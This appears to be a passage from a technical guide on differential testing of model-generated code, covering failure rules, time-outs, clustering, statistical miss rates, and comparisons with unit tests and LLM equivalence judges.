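Dropping every input on which either program fails gives a score for how often the two programs agree when both return an answer. Under this rule, B matches A perfectly, because the only input on which they differ is removed. D has no score, because no inputs are left.

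If a failure never counts as a match, the score is the share of inputs on which both programs give the same answer. This score is useful to someone who needs an answer every time, but it is a strange measure of equivalence. A program that fails on two of five inputs would match an exact copy of itself on only three.

B and C tie when joint failures count as matches, although C is clearly worse. C prints the wrong mean for 1 and 2, while B differs from A only on the empty input, which has no mean. The tie disappears if the tester removes the empty input and `a` as invalid before the comparison. A then agrees with B on all three remaining inputs and with C on two, whichever rule applies. Only D's result, which is either 0/3 or undefined, still depends on the rule.

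Counting joint failures as matches is especially risky when there is no reference program and the tester picks a candidate from the largest behaviour cluster. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates crash on every input for unrelated reasons, 35 are correct, and 25 are wrong in various ways. The 40 broken programs form the largest cluster, so the tester picks one of them. The tester can avoid this by first removing candidates that never produce an output, then clustering the rest.

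### Rules that existing tools use

DIFUZZI counts a match when both programs fail on the same input. The reference programs failed on only 8 inputs, so this rule could have added at most 8 matches in total to the DIFUZZI scores that Dristi and Dwyer reported.

He et al. measure the distance between two candidates using only the inputs on which both produce valid results. If there are no such inputs, they set the distance to its maximum of 1, so A and D would count as completely different. They choose the inputs separately for each pair, which limits the effect of one bad candidate on comparisons between the others. If they dropped every input on which any candidate failed, D's failures alone would rule out all five inputs, leaving none on which to compare A, B and C.

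*Ghostwriting tests for you* describes a stricter rule in Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. The library can write a test that checks whether several functions are equivalent. By default, the functions must return equal values, so an error in any of them makes the test fail. An optional setting also accepts inputs on which all the functions raise the same type of error. The documentation suggests this setting for code synthesis, where a program or model writes the code.

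### Invalid programs and invalid inputs

Shypula and colleagues call a program valid only if it runs without an error and returns a non-null result on every test input. When they measure how varied a model's programs are, they count two invalid programs as the same, and a valid and an invalid program as different.

This rule makes all four programs in the example's printed results invalid because of the single input `a`. But `a` is not a number, so stopping with an error is reasonable. If the tester removes `a`, only B is valid, because A and C fail on the empty input. If the tester also removes the empty input, A, B and C are valid and only D is invalid, which is the sensible result. The rule therefore depends on every test input being valid, because one invalid input can make it reject a whole set of good programs.

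A validator can check that the task allows an input before any program runs. If the validator is right, a candidate that crashes on an accepted input has failed on a valid one. The online judge that Deng and colleagues used runs the reference and the candidate only if the validator accepts the input. One of their problem sets, from the USA Computing Olympiad, came without validators, so they wrote one for each of its 39 problems. *CodeHacker* describes a validator that required certain numbers to be at least 1, although the task also allowed 0, so a candidate that failed only on 0 would have seemed correct.

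Some inputs break a rule that the task never states. In one task that Allamanis and Yin used, a function takes a number of students, and ProbeGen tested it with negative numbers. On such inputs, some programs raise an error and others return a meaningless value. To filter out irrelevant differences, Allamanis and Yin therefore instruct a language model to ignore how programs handle errors when an input breaks the task's rules. Without this filter, 43% of the programs that passed the unit tests would have counted as different from the reference solution, instead of 24%. They add that the differences it ignores can still cause or spread bugs in real software.

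As with the comparison rules, the tester should therefore decide which inputs are valid before seeing any mismatches. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in FEAgent, a tool that uses language models to predict how two programs will behave and is meant for code that is difficult or unsafe to run. The user must first specify the allowed inputs, the behaviour to compare, any assumptions about files, clocks and outside services, and how to treat time-outs. The tool may keep other inputs for a separate robustness test, but they cannot affect whether the programs count as equivalent.

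### When two failures count as the same

So far, a joint failure has meant any two failures on the same input. A stricter rule could also require the same exit code, but this often adds little. Python normally exits with code 1 both after an uncaught error and when a program deliberately stops by calling `sys.exit` with an error message, so a crash and a deliberate rejection can have the same code. A non-zero code does not always mean failure either. The search tool `grep` returns 1 if it finds no matching lines and 2 if an error occurs.

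For Python functions, the tester can compare the errors themselves. CrossHair's *The Details* documents a tool that looks for inputs on which two functions differ. It offers three settings: all errors match, errors of the same type match, or both the type and the message must be the same. The choice would affect the four programs in the example as follows:

- If all errors match, A and D agree on the empty input and on `a`, so their score is 2/5.
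- If the types must match, the score falls to 1/5. On the empty input, A raises a `ZeroDivisionError` and D a `NameError`. On `a`, both raise a `ValueError` while reading the input, before D reaches its faulty line.
- If the messages must match too, A and C no longer agree on `a`. A reports that it could not convert the text to a float, while C reports an invalid whole number.

None of the three settings treats an error as equal to a returned value. In one of CrossHair's examples, a function decides whether a reply means "yes". The old version returns "false" for any reply it does not recognise, while the new version raises a `ValueError`. The developer may have intended this difference.

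Error types matter when other code depends on them. *MatchFixAgent* (2025) describes a tool for checking code translations between programming languages. The tool would flag a translation that replaces a specific `FileNotFoundError` with a general `IOException`. With the general error, code that creates a file when it is missing could no longer tell a missing file from a damaged disk. FEAgent likewise requires error types to match by default, and leaves the comparison of error messages to the user.

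Comparing exception types can also be too strict. If a task says only that a function must reject negative numbers, a `ValueError` and a custom error may serve equally well. For complete command-line tools, it is often enough to record whether the program gave an answer, rejected the input or crashed. Two tools that reject a damaged file then match even if their error messages differ, but neither matches a tool that crashes on it.

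### Time-outs near the limit

If a program usually takes about as long as the limit allows, it may finish in one run and time out in the next. Suppose it times out with probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance that two runs of the same program end differently is

2p(1 − p).

This reaches 50% when p is one half, so a program may appear to differ from an exact copy. Saving the running times makes such cases easy to find.

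*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compares programs written by people and by 14 language models in C, C++, Java and Pascal. It limits each test to 0.2 seconds, adjusted for Java's start-up time. Without the adjustment, a fast Java program could time out before doing any work. The harness also stops testing a program after 30 time-outs in a row, which saves much computing time but can make the result depend on the order of the tests. If a program is too slow for 30 large inputs, testing would stop if those inputs came in a row, but not if small inputs separated them.

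A program that times out may still be correct. Ravuri and Amarasinghe looked at about 110 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, for which the largest behaviour cluster contained programs that failed the benchmark's tests. In 52 of these tasks, the programs used a valid method but were too slow. Counting them as wrong makes sense in a contest with a time limit, but a time-out doesn't show whether two programs compute the same function.

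When both programs time out, there are no final answers to compare. One may be in an endless loop while the other is a second away from the correct result, so "undecided" is a better verdict than "match". When only one program times out, the verdict can depend on how much longer it ran than the other. If the reference answers in 10 milliseconds and the candidate is still running after a minute, most users would call that a difference in behaviour, even though the candidate might eventually print the right answer.

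Kachroo and colleagues let FEAgent return "unclear" instead of choosing between "equivalent" and "inequivalent". When they later ran the programs to check its predictions, they recorded a case as inconclusive if a time-out or harness limitation prevented a decision. In one set of 109 predicted differences, the runs confirmed 94, did not reproduce 14 and were inconclusive for one.

### Dropping inputs can favour weak programs

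Inputs on which programs fail are often harder than the rest, so dropping them makes the test easier. Suppose a tester compares two candidates with a reference on 80 easy inputs and 20 hard ones. Both candidates give the right answer on all the easy inputs. On the hard ones, the strong candidate gives 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the weak candidate crashes every time.

| Failure rule | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
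|---|---|---|
| Count a crash as a mismatch | 90/100 | 80/100 |
| Drop an input only for the candidate that crashes | 90/100 | 80/80 |
| Drop an input for both if either candidate crashes | 80/80 | 80/80 |

Dropping inputs separately for each candidate gives the weak candidate a perfect score and puts it ahead. Anyone who knew the rule could raise a candidate's score by making it stop with an error on difficult inputs. Dropping the same inputs for both candidates is fairer, but it hides the strong candidate's ten mistakes. Under this rule, adding a weak program to the comparison can also raise the scores of all the others.

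Excluding whole programs can introduce a similar bias. The software diversity study removed programs that were wrong on every test, from both the human-written and the model-written sets. Using the same rule for both is reasonable, but the remaining programs are better on average than the original sets. If models had written more of the removed programs, the rule would have improved their results more.

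The refactoring study by Dristi and Dwyer excluded 830 rewrites, which could make its comparison between models misleading if some models lost many more than others. Readers can work out some of these losses from the published percentages. When GPT-4o simplified the 164 HumanEval programs, 8.53% of the rewrites kept in the analysis changed the program's behaviour. The only fraction with a denominator of at most 164 that rounds to 8.53% is 11/129, so 35 rewrites were missing. The other HumanEval percentages and totals imply that between 118 and 131 rewrites remained for each combination of model and refactoring type.

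The exclusions on HumanEval were therefore spread fairly evenly across the models, which suggests that many had a shared cause, such as original programs that the fuzzing set-up could not run. If so, the models' ranking on HumanEval is less biased than one might expect from the number of exclusions. Counting every excluded rewrite as a failure is also probably too pessimistic.

### What to report

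A score should be published with its failure rule, which states what counts as a failure and whether two failures must be of the same type to count as a match. Publishing four counts for each pair of programs is even better: same answer, different answers, one failure and two failures. Readers can then calculate the score under any of the four rules. If time-outs are treated as undecided, they need a separate count.

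The number of inputs kept matters as much as the percentage on which the programs agree. If the tester drops every input on which either A or B fails, the two agree on 100% of the inputs that remain, but there are only three. If a study excludes whole programs, it should report how many of each model's programs it excluded and why.

Each program's failure rate shows how much it contributed to the missing comparisons. In the example, A and C each fail on two of the five inputs, B on one and D on all five. Reporting crashes, rejections and time-outs separately would help readers distinguish broken programs from those that are slow or deliberately reject some inputs.

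The tester should also list the inputs on which every program failed. In the example the only one is `a`, and any reader can see that the input caused the failures. If the list contained `7` instead, the harness would be the first thing to check.

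## Turning matches and mismatches into scores

After running the programs and normalising their outcome records, the tester still has to turn them into a verdict or a number. Suppose a task says only that a function receives a non-empty list of integers, and leaves open what to compute. Six candidates give these results:

| Candidate | What it returns | `[2, 4]` | `[5]` | `[3, 3, 3]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
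| `total` | The sum | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| `total_loop` | The sum, added up in a loop | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| `largest` | The largest number | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| `last` | The last number | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| `length` | How many numbers there are | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `broken` | Nothing, because it always crashes | fails | fails | fails |

Let n be the number of candidates, here 6, and m the number of inputs, here 3. Let T(P) be the tuple of program P's normalised outcomes, such as (6, 5, 9) for `total`. The table below gives the usual measures, with their values before and after the tester adds the input `[4, 2]`. The rows that compare two programs use `largest` and `last`.

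| Measure | Formula | Three inputs | With `[4, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | "yes" if T(P) = T(Q), otherwise "no" | yes | no |
| Similarity score | inputs on which P and Q match / m | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Number of behaviour clusters | number of different tuples | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the largest cluster | size of the largest cluster / n | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Distinct valid behaviours per sample | number of different tuples from valid candidates / n | 3/6 | 4/6 |
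| Mean pairwise difference | pairs with different tuples / (n(n − 1)/2) | 13/15 | 14/15 |

A candidate is valid here if it returns a result on every input, so only `broken` is invalid. In the table, a failure counts as an outcome like any other, and a different rule for failures would change some of the values.

Testing an extra input can split a cluster of programs that had behaved alike, but it cannot merge two clusters. More testing can therefore change an equivalence verdict from "yes" to "no", but a "no" is final. A similarity score may rise or fall as inputs are added. Dristi and Dwyer include both measures in DIFUZZI, where the verdict is "yes" only if the score is exactly 1. Users who need only the verdict can save time by setting the tool to stop at the first mismatch.

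The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about a large set of programs. If 100 rewrites each match their originals on 95% of the inputs, the mean similarity score is 0.95 and the share of "yes" verdicts is 0%. If 95 rewrites match on every input and the other five match on none, the mean score is still 0.95, but the share of "yes" verdicts is 95%.

### One run per program and input

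Clustering does not require a separate test of each pair. The harness runs every candidate once on every input, which takes n × m runs, and then groups the candidates by their saved tuples:

```python
from collections import defaultdict

def cluster(outcomes):
    groups = defaultdict(list)
    for name, results in outcomes.items():
        groups[tuple(results)].append(name)
    return list(groups.values())
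```

Running each of 100 candidates once on each of 300 inputs takes 30,000 runs. A harness that ran both programs afresh for each of the 4,950 pairs would need 2.97 million, or n − 1 times as many. The saved outcomes are also enough to compute every pair's similarity score. Ravuri and Amarasinghe cluster candidates this way and note that the runs use few resources compared with the n + m language model calls that generate the programs and inputs.

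The shortcut works only if all candidates run on the same inputs, each gives the same result every time, and matching means equality after normalisation. DIFUZZI doesn't meet the first condition because it chooses new inputs for each pair, guided by the coverage of those two programs. This is practical for comparing a few candidates with one reference, but comparing all pairs among 100 candidates would take 4,950 fuzzing sessions, or up to 82.5 hours at the default limit of 60 seconds each.

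*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* uses a coarser grouping, which puts programs in the same "score class" if they pass and fail the same tests. Suppose the task above had asked for the sum. A function that returned the smallest number would give 2, 5 and 3, so like `largest` it would pass only the test with `[5]`. The two functions would share a score class but not a behaviour cluster. Score classes are enough for studying which programs fail together, but assigning them requires knowing the correct answer for every input.

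### The chance of missing a difference

The example of the two functions that differ only on ties used a formula for the chance of missing a difference. If the difference affects a share d of the inputs, each independent draw misses it with probability 1 − d, so m draws all miss it with probability

(1 − d)^m.

The formula gives these chances of a miss:

| Share of inputs affected | 100 draws | 300 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | Draws needed for a 5% chance |
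|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.005% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/d. A tenfold rarer difference therefore takes about ten times as many draws to find.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on d when a test finds no mismatches. If all 1,000 draws match, solving (1 − d)^1000 = 0.05 gives d ≈ 0.3%. If the true share were higher, the chance of 1,000 matches would have been less than 5%, so 0.3% is called a 95% confidence bound. For m draws that all match, the bound is about 3/m. A 95% confidence bound of 0.3% does not mean that d has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on how likely a difference was before the test.

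A bound of 0.3% may not be good enough. A program that handles a million requests a day could return a different result for 3,000 of them without exceeding it. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million matching draws.

The verdict's dependence on m, the number of inputs, also affects comparisons between studies. If a rewrite differs from its original on 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 random inputs have a 63% chance of exposing the difference, and 2,000 have an 86% chance. A study that tests more inputs will therefore report more broken rewrites even if the rewrites are no worse.

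Clustering many candidates makes it more likely that some rare difference will go unnoticed. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are correct and the other 50 each go wrong on a different 1% of the inputs. After 300 randomly drawn inputs, each faulty candidate has a 5% chance of matching the correct ones on all of them. On average, two or three faulty candidates will end up in the correct cluster.

### Do a few hundred tests suffice?

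Ravuri and Amarasinghe use the formula to argue that a few hundred random tests will almost certainly expose a difference unless extremely few inputs trigger it. They add that most real defects, such as off-by-one errors and mishandled edge cases, affect a sizeable share of inputs.

300 random draws are enough to catch common differences. If two programs disagree on 5% of inputs, the chance of missing the difference is about one in five million. But if they disagree on 0.1% of inputs, which is still not a negligible share, the chance of missing it is 74%. Ordinary coding mistakes can cause differences about this rare. `top_first` and `top_last` differ by a single character and disagree on only 0.15% of the random lists in the earlier example, so 300 draws miss the difference 64% of the time.

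Ravuri and Amarasinghe's error analysis includes cases of this type. In some tasks, the programs in the largest cluster had a one-line mistake, such as `<` instead of `<=`, that broke only edge cases. This is evidence against the idea that such errors usually show up on a large share of inputs. It does not prove that the tests were at fault, because most of the candidates may have shared the mistake.

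The formula also requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, and few testers choose inputs that way. In coverage-guided fuzzing, each input depends on earlier ones, so a thousand inputs might consist of ten groups of 100 near-copies. If all the inputs in a group behave alike, the thousand inputs count as only ten draws, which have a 90% chance of missing a difference that affects 1% of inputs. Fuzzing can also do much better than random draws, because coverage may lead it to a rare branch, and the formula can't be used to determine in advance whether it will do better or worse.

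Discarding duplicate inputs, as DIFUZZI does, helps when a task has few valid inputs. If there are only 500, testing 500 distinct inputs covers them all, so matching outputs on every one prove that two deterministic programs are equivalent. Drawing 500 inputs independently would produce many repeats and leave some inputs untested.

The formula doesn't apply to hand-picked inputs either, because they aren't drawn at random. Testing an empty list, a single number and a tie may reveal more than testing 1,000 random lists, but if the outputs match on all three, the tester can't calculate a bound on d from them.

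GPT-4o wrote the inputs in the experiments by Ravuri and Amarasinghe. If each input comes from an independent call with the same prompt, the formula applies, but d is the share of inputs written by GPT-4o on which the programs differ, which may be far from the share users would encounter. If GPT-4o never writes an input with a tie, d is 0 for `top_first` and `top_last`, and the chance of missing the difference stays at 100% after any number of calls.

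Dristi and Dwyer's tests of DIFUZZI give some evidence of how often roughly a thousand inputs are too few. They paired each reference program with a mutant (a copy with one small change) and with an independently written program. DIFUZZI ran an average of about 918 inputs per pair. Of the pairs that the benchmarks' own tests had already shown to differ, it found a difference in all those with a mutant but missed 8% of those with an independently written program.

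If the inputs had been random draws, most of these misses would have been differences that affected less than about 0.3% of inputs. The benchmarks' own tests, typically about 100 to 950 per task, had found the same differences, so it is more likely that at least some of the misses occurred because DIFUZZI's generator rarely or never produced the type of input that mattered.

### One bug, many similarity scores

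If the inputs are drawn independently from a distribution, the similarity score estimates the probability that two programs agree on a new input from that distribution. With 950 matches in 1,000 draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and using a different input distribution can change the score by much more.

The leap-year functions `leap_short` and `leap_long` are a good example. They differ on only 12 years, all of them multiples of 100 before 1582. Their similarity score depends on which years the tester tries:

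| Inputs | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Every year from 1900 to 2100 | 1 |
| Every year from 1 to 12,000 | 0.999 |
| Every year from 1 to 1581 | 0.992 |
| Every hundredth year from 100 to 2400 | 0.5 |
| Only the 12 years on which they differ | 0 |

All five scores are correct for their inputs. The difference will never affect a calendar app for current appointments, but it may regularly affect a program for dating medieval documents. Testing only century years makes sense if the tester knows that leap-year code tends to go wrong there, but the resulting score of 0.5 doesn't measure how often users would notice the difference.

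A similarity score needs a description of the inputs used to compute it. If a generated program will replace one already in use, a sample of the existing program's real inputs gives the most meaningful agreement rate, provided the replacement will receive similar inputs.

Dristi and Dwyer compared DIFUZZI's scores for 500 pairs of programs with how often the programs agreed on the benchmarks' own tests. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both methods put the pairs in the same order. This is good evidence that DIFUZZI can usually distinguish a nearly equivalent candidate from a very different one. A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, however, so it does not show that the two methods gave similar scores. A tester can therefore trust a ranking of candidates more than the difference between 0.97 and 0.99.

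### Counting distinct behaviours

If a task doesn't specify what to compute, there is no reference to match, and the tester may instead want to know how many different programs a model can write. Shypula and colleagues use both variety measures from the opening table, distinct valid behaviours per sample and the mean pairwise difference.

Distinct valid behaviours per sample tends to fall as the sample grows. If a model produces behaviour k with probability p_k, the expected number of distinct behaviours among n programs is

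Σ (1 − (1 − p_k)^n),

where the sum runs over all valid behaviours. Each new program adds at most one behaviour, and becomes less and less likely to add any. Suppose a model always writes valid programs and has four equally likely behaviours:

| Programs sampled | Distinct behaviours per sample | Mean pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

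The figures are expected values. Two models can be compared on distinct behaviours per sample only if they have the same number of valid programs. Otherwise a model with four valid programs that all behave differently would get a perfect score of 1 and beat a model with 20 distinct behaviours among 30 valid programs, which would score 0.67.

The mean pairwise difference avoids this problem. Two independently sampled programs behave alike with probability Σ p_k², so the expected difference is

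1 − Σ p_k²

for any sample of at least two programs. Small samples give noisier results, but not systematically higher or lower ones.

Shypula and colleagues reach the same limit for large samples, though their appendix contains two slips that don't affect their conclusions. Proving that the number of distinct behaviours per sample tends to zero requires an upper bound on the number of clusters, but they write a lower bound. They also give the limit of the pairwise measure as 2 Σ π_k π_h over all k ≠ h, where π_k is the share of programs with behaviour k. This is correct only if each pair of behaviours counts once. Under the usual reading, which includes both orders, two equally common behaviours would give 1 instead of 0.5.

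The pairwise measure has a more serious weakness, because its failure rule counts a valid and an invalid program as different. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 16 are valid and identical and 16 crash. Of the 496 pairs, 16 × 16 = 256 combine a valid program with an invalid one. The score is therefore 256/496, or about 0.52, although the model has only one working behaviour. If all 32 programs had been valid and identical, the score would have been 0. The number of distinct valid behaviours per sample is 1/32 in both cases.

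This does not distort the study's main results, because Shypula and colleagues use distinct valid behaviours per sample for the full sets of 32 programs, and the pairwise form when they compare only valid programs, where no mixed pairs can arise. For separate experiments on written text, they define the distance as 0 if either item is invalid, which would give the example above a score of 0.

### How post-training changed the variety of programs

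Shypula and colleagues studied whether training a language model to give better answers makes its programs less varied. They created 108 open-ended tasks by removing the goals from competitive programming problems. One task specifies only that the function receives up to 30 sets of four real numbers. For each task, they sampled 32 programs from each model and ran them on at least ten inputs.

The main comparison covers 19 models from Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024) families, including versions that others post-trained. These models are at least two generations old, and current ones may behave differently. The researchers tried three prompts: one without examples, one with two examples, and one with two examples and written reasoning.

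The models are grouped by how they were trained. A base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example answers. Preference tuning then trains it to favour answers with better ratings, either directly on pairs of answers (DPO) or through reinforcement learning. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. An absolute value above 0.8 counts as large, and a positive value means the group after the arrow scored higher.

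| Comparison | Share of valid programs | Distinct valid behaviours per sample | Pairwise difference among valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → all post-trained | 1.33 | 1.34 | – |
| Supervised → all preference-tuned | 0.97 | 0.77 | −1.31 |
| Supervised → DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.71 |
| Supervised → reinforcement learning | 3.19 | 2.49 | −3.12 |
| DPO → reinforcement learning | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.43 |

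Preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid behaviours overall than supervised ones, but their valid programs duplicated one another more often. Both can be true. For example, if a model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts and they all behave differently, it scores 8/32 = 0.25 on distinct behaviours, with a pairwise difference of 1 among its valid programs. If a second model writes 28 valid programs, of which 17 behave alike and 11 are unique, it scores 12/32 = 0.375, but its pairwise difference is only 0.64. The second model is better for a user who wants as many different working programs as possible from 32 attempts.

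The advantage over supervised models comes mainly from reinforcement learning. In the table, none of the differences between supervised and DPO models was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the drop in variety among valid programs came close. None of the differences between DPO and reinforcement learning was significant either.

The very large effect sizes for reinforcement learning rest on three reinforcement-learned models, each tested under three prompts, because Shypula and colleagues compared models only within a family. The p-value of 0.004 is the lowest their statistical test can give for the resulting nine pairs. In every pair, the reinforcement-learned model must therefore have produced more distinct behaviours but less varied valid programs. This pattern is consistent, but the nine pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same three related models. Cohen's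 d also doesn't measure how many extra behaviours a user would get, since even a modest gap between groups gives a high value if the models within each group score alike.

Compared with supervised models, preference-tuned models produced more working programs, but with more duplicates among them. This is a more accurate summary than the paper's own, which is that preference tuning reduces variety in the form of programs while preserving variety in what they do. The full samples support the paper's summary, since the variety of code structure fell (−1.30) and the number of distinct valid behaviours rose. Among valid programs, however, behaviour became less varied (−1.31), while the variety of code structure showed no significant change (−0.32).

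Comparing the programs' text instead of their behaviour would have led to a different conclusion about base models. They scored as much more varied than the post-trained models (an effect of −1.53) on a similarity measure that uses a neural network's representation of the code. That measure counts unusual code as variety even if the code doesn't run.

The number of test inputs could affect the count of behaviours. With only ten inputs, the smallest number allowed, two programs that differ on 10% of inputs have a 35% chance of landing in the same cluster, if the inputs resemble random draws. Shypula and colleagues accept such misses because they can only lower the measured variety. That is true for a single model, but the misses could still distort a comparison between models if one model's programs differ in subtler ways than another's.

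The other feature is that programs don't have to return a particular type, so the same calculation can count as two behaviours. To address this, the researchers ran an additional experiment in which they accepted only lists of fewer than 1,000 integers and told the models about this restriction. Preference-tuned models still produced more distinct behaviours than supervised ones (effect size 1.04), and reinforcement learning again had a large advantage over supervised training (3.14). Differences in type therefore do not explain the main result. In this experiment, DPO models did slightly better than reinforcement-learned ones (effect size 0.44, p = 0.039).

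Larger models produced slightly more distinct behaviours than smaller ones from the same family (0.26). But when Shypula and colleagues divided each model's score by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), small models scored higher, down to 500 million parameters. The measure almost guarantees this result. No model can score above 1, so a model with 70 billion parameters can reach at most 0.014 per billion. A model with 500 million parameters gets 0.063 per billion if only one of its 32 attempts at each task produces a valid program.

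Someone generating a large collection of programs would do better to compare the cost per new behaviour, including failed attempts. The result of this comparison may also depend on the collection's size. Shypula and colleagues sampled only 32 programs per task and leave open whether some types of model run out of new behaviours sooner than others.

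## What it catches that unit tests and language-model judges miss

Most evaluations of generated code rely on unit tests, and some ask a language model to judge the code without running it. Differential testing finds differences that both methods miss, though each method also finds some that differential testing misses.

### Rewrites that pass their tests

In their February 2026 refactoring study, Dristi and Dwyer compared fuzzing with the unit tests of three benchmarks. They took all 164 reference solutions from HumanEval and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. Six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5-Coder, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) rewrote each solution once for speed and once for simplicity. Both prompts told the model to return the program unchanged if it could not change it safely.

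The equivalence check, Eq@DFuzz, used 2,000 fuzzed inputs for single functions and 1,000 for the complete programs in APPS, and a single mismatch counted as a failure. GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate (19%) and Codestral the highest (35%). Simplifying a program was about as risky as speeding it up. Dristi and Dwyer then ran the benchmarks' own tests on the rewrites that had failed the check:

| Benchmark | Rewrites checked | Behaviour changed | Changed, but passed every benchmark test |
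|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 |
| APPS | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 |
| All | 3,538 | 933 (26%) | 202 |

The tests missed 202 of the 933 changes, or 22%. A developer who accepted every rewrite that passed the tests would have accepted those 202 along with at most 2,605 that also passed the fuzzing check, so at least 7% of the accepted rewrites would have behaved differently from the original.

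APPS has far more tests per problem than the other two benchmarks, yet its tests missed just as large a share. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the tests exercise similar paths through the code. Another reason may be that APPS consists of complete programs, which have more special cases to get wrong.

Current models probably have lower overall failure rates than these. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the paper links to base versions of CodeLlama, Qwen-2.5-Coder and Olmo-3 rather than post-trained ones. The share of failures that tests miss won't necessarily shrink as models improve, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be in unusual cases that few tests cover.

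Here is an example of a difference that tests can miss. Both functions add up the first n digits after the decimal point of a/b:

```python
def digits_exact(a, b, n):
    total = 0
    for _ in range(n):
        a = a % b * 10
        total += a // b
    return total

def digits_float(a, b, n):
    text = str(a / b)
    start = text.index(".") + 1
    return sum(int(c) for c in text[start:start + n])
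```

`digits_exact` and `digits_float` are shortened versions of two contest programs that Kachroo and colleagues compared. The contest site had accepted both programs. For a = 10 and b = 3, both functions return 15 when n is 5. When n is 16, `digits_exact` returns 48 and `digits_float` returns 50, because Python prints 10/3 as 3.3333333333333335. Tests that cover only a few digits will not reveal this difference.

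In another example, a language model wrote a patch for the web framework Django. After renaming a content type, the developers' fix clears the whole content-type cache, but the model's patch clears only the default database's part of it. A site with several databases could therefore keep using an outdated entry. The model's patch passed all the tests, and comparing return values would not reveal the difference either, because both versions return the same value.

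### DIFUZZI and the judges

A language-model judge reads two programs and estimates how similarly they behave. Dristi and Dwyer compared three such judges with DIFUZZI on its 500 test pairs, which match each reference program with a mutant and with an independently written program. The tasks came from five benchmarks, 50 from each. Contestants wrote the independent programs for two benchmarks, and Qwen 2.5 Coder wrote them for the other three.

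Each judge received the task description and both programs and gave a score from 0 to 1. The comparison also included CodeScore, a model trained on Python execution results to predict the share of tests a program will pass. The "ground truth" for each pair was the share of the benchmark's tests on which the two programs agreed.

| Method | Rank correlation with ground truth | Differences found in mutants | Differences found in other pairs | Counterexamples that worked, other pairs |
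|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUZZI | 0.94 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.86 | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 0.63 | 95% | 51% | 11% |
| CodeScore (Python only) | 0.35 | – | – | – |

The judges found nearly all the differences in mutants. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the judges may have learned common mutation patterns in training. Independently written programs were harder to judge because they differ from the reference in many places, and most of those differences do not affect the result.

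DIFUZZI's scores correlate better with the ground truth than the judges' scores do, for a reason unrelated to how well the judges analysed the code. DIFUZZI's score and the ground truth are both agreement rates, measured on different sets of inputs, so the correlation between them does not measure how close either comes to true equivalence. A judge has to estimate an agreement rate without access to the benchmark's inputs. The two leap-year functions from an earlier example had an agreement rate of 0.999 on one set of years and 0.5 on another, so a judge could describe their difference perfectly and still give a score far from the benchmark's.

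The detection rates are easier to interpret, because a judge only had to score a pair below 1 to detect a difference that the benchmark tests had shown. However, they do not account for false alarms, so a judge that scored every pair 0.9 would have detected 100% of the differences. DIFUZZI is less prone to false alarms because it reports a difference only when the two programs produce different outputs, although an input that the task does not allow can still cause a false alarm.

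DIFUZZI's 92% covers only differences that the benchmark tests had already caught, and any that those tests missed are likely to be harder to find. There is good reason to use both fuzzing and tests, since fuzzing missed some of the differences that the benchmark tests caught, but in the refactoring study it found changes that the tests had missed.

All of DIFUZZI's counterexamples worked because it had already run them. A tester can also run the counterexamples a judge suggests and discard those that don't work, much as ProbeGen does with its probes.

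Kimi K2.5, the best of the judges, found 82% of the differences in independently written programs. DIFUZZI, which ran the code using a fuzzer and input generators written by Kimi K2.5, found 92%. Because both methods used the same model, this comparison partly separates the effect of running the code from the quality of the model. The result for Qwen 2.5 Coder is harder to interpret because it judged many programs that it had written itself.

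### Asking a model for a verdict

In *EquiBench*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. Each model received a definition of equivalence and both programs, and had to answer yes or no.

| Pairs | How the equivalent versions differ | Average of 19 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A compiler removed code that had no effect | 49.0% | 76.2% |
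| CUDA (code for graphics chips) | A compiler arranged the same calculation differently | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| x86-64 machine instructions | A search program found another sequence and verified it | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | Two contestants solved the same problem | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Python, renamed variables | A tool changed the names | 78.1% | 96.5% |
| Python, both changes | Two contestants' programs, with changed names | 68.5% | 88.5% |

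OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, with 82.3%. The models tended to judge whether two programs were equivalent by how similar their text was. Cao and colleagues tried adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning with four of the models, but neither made much difference.

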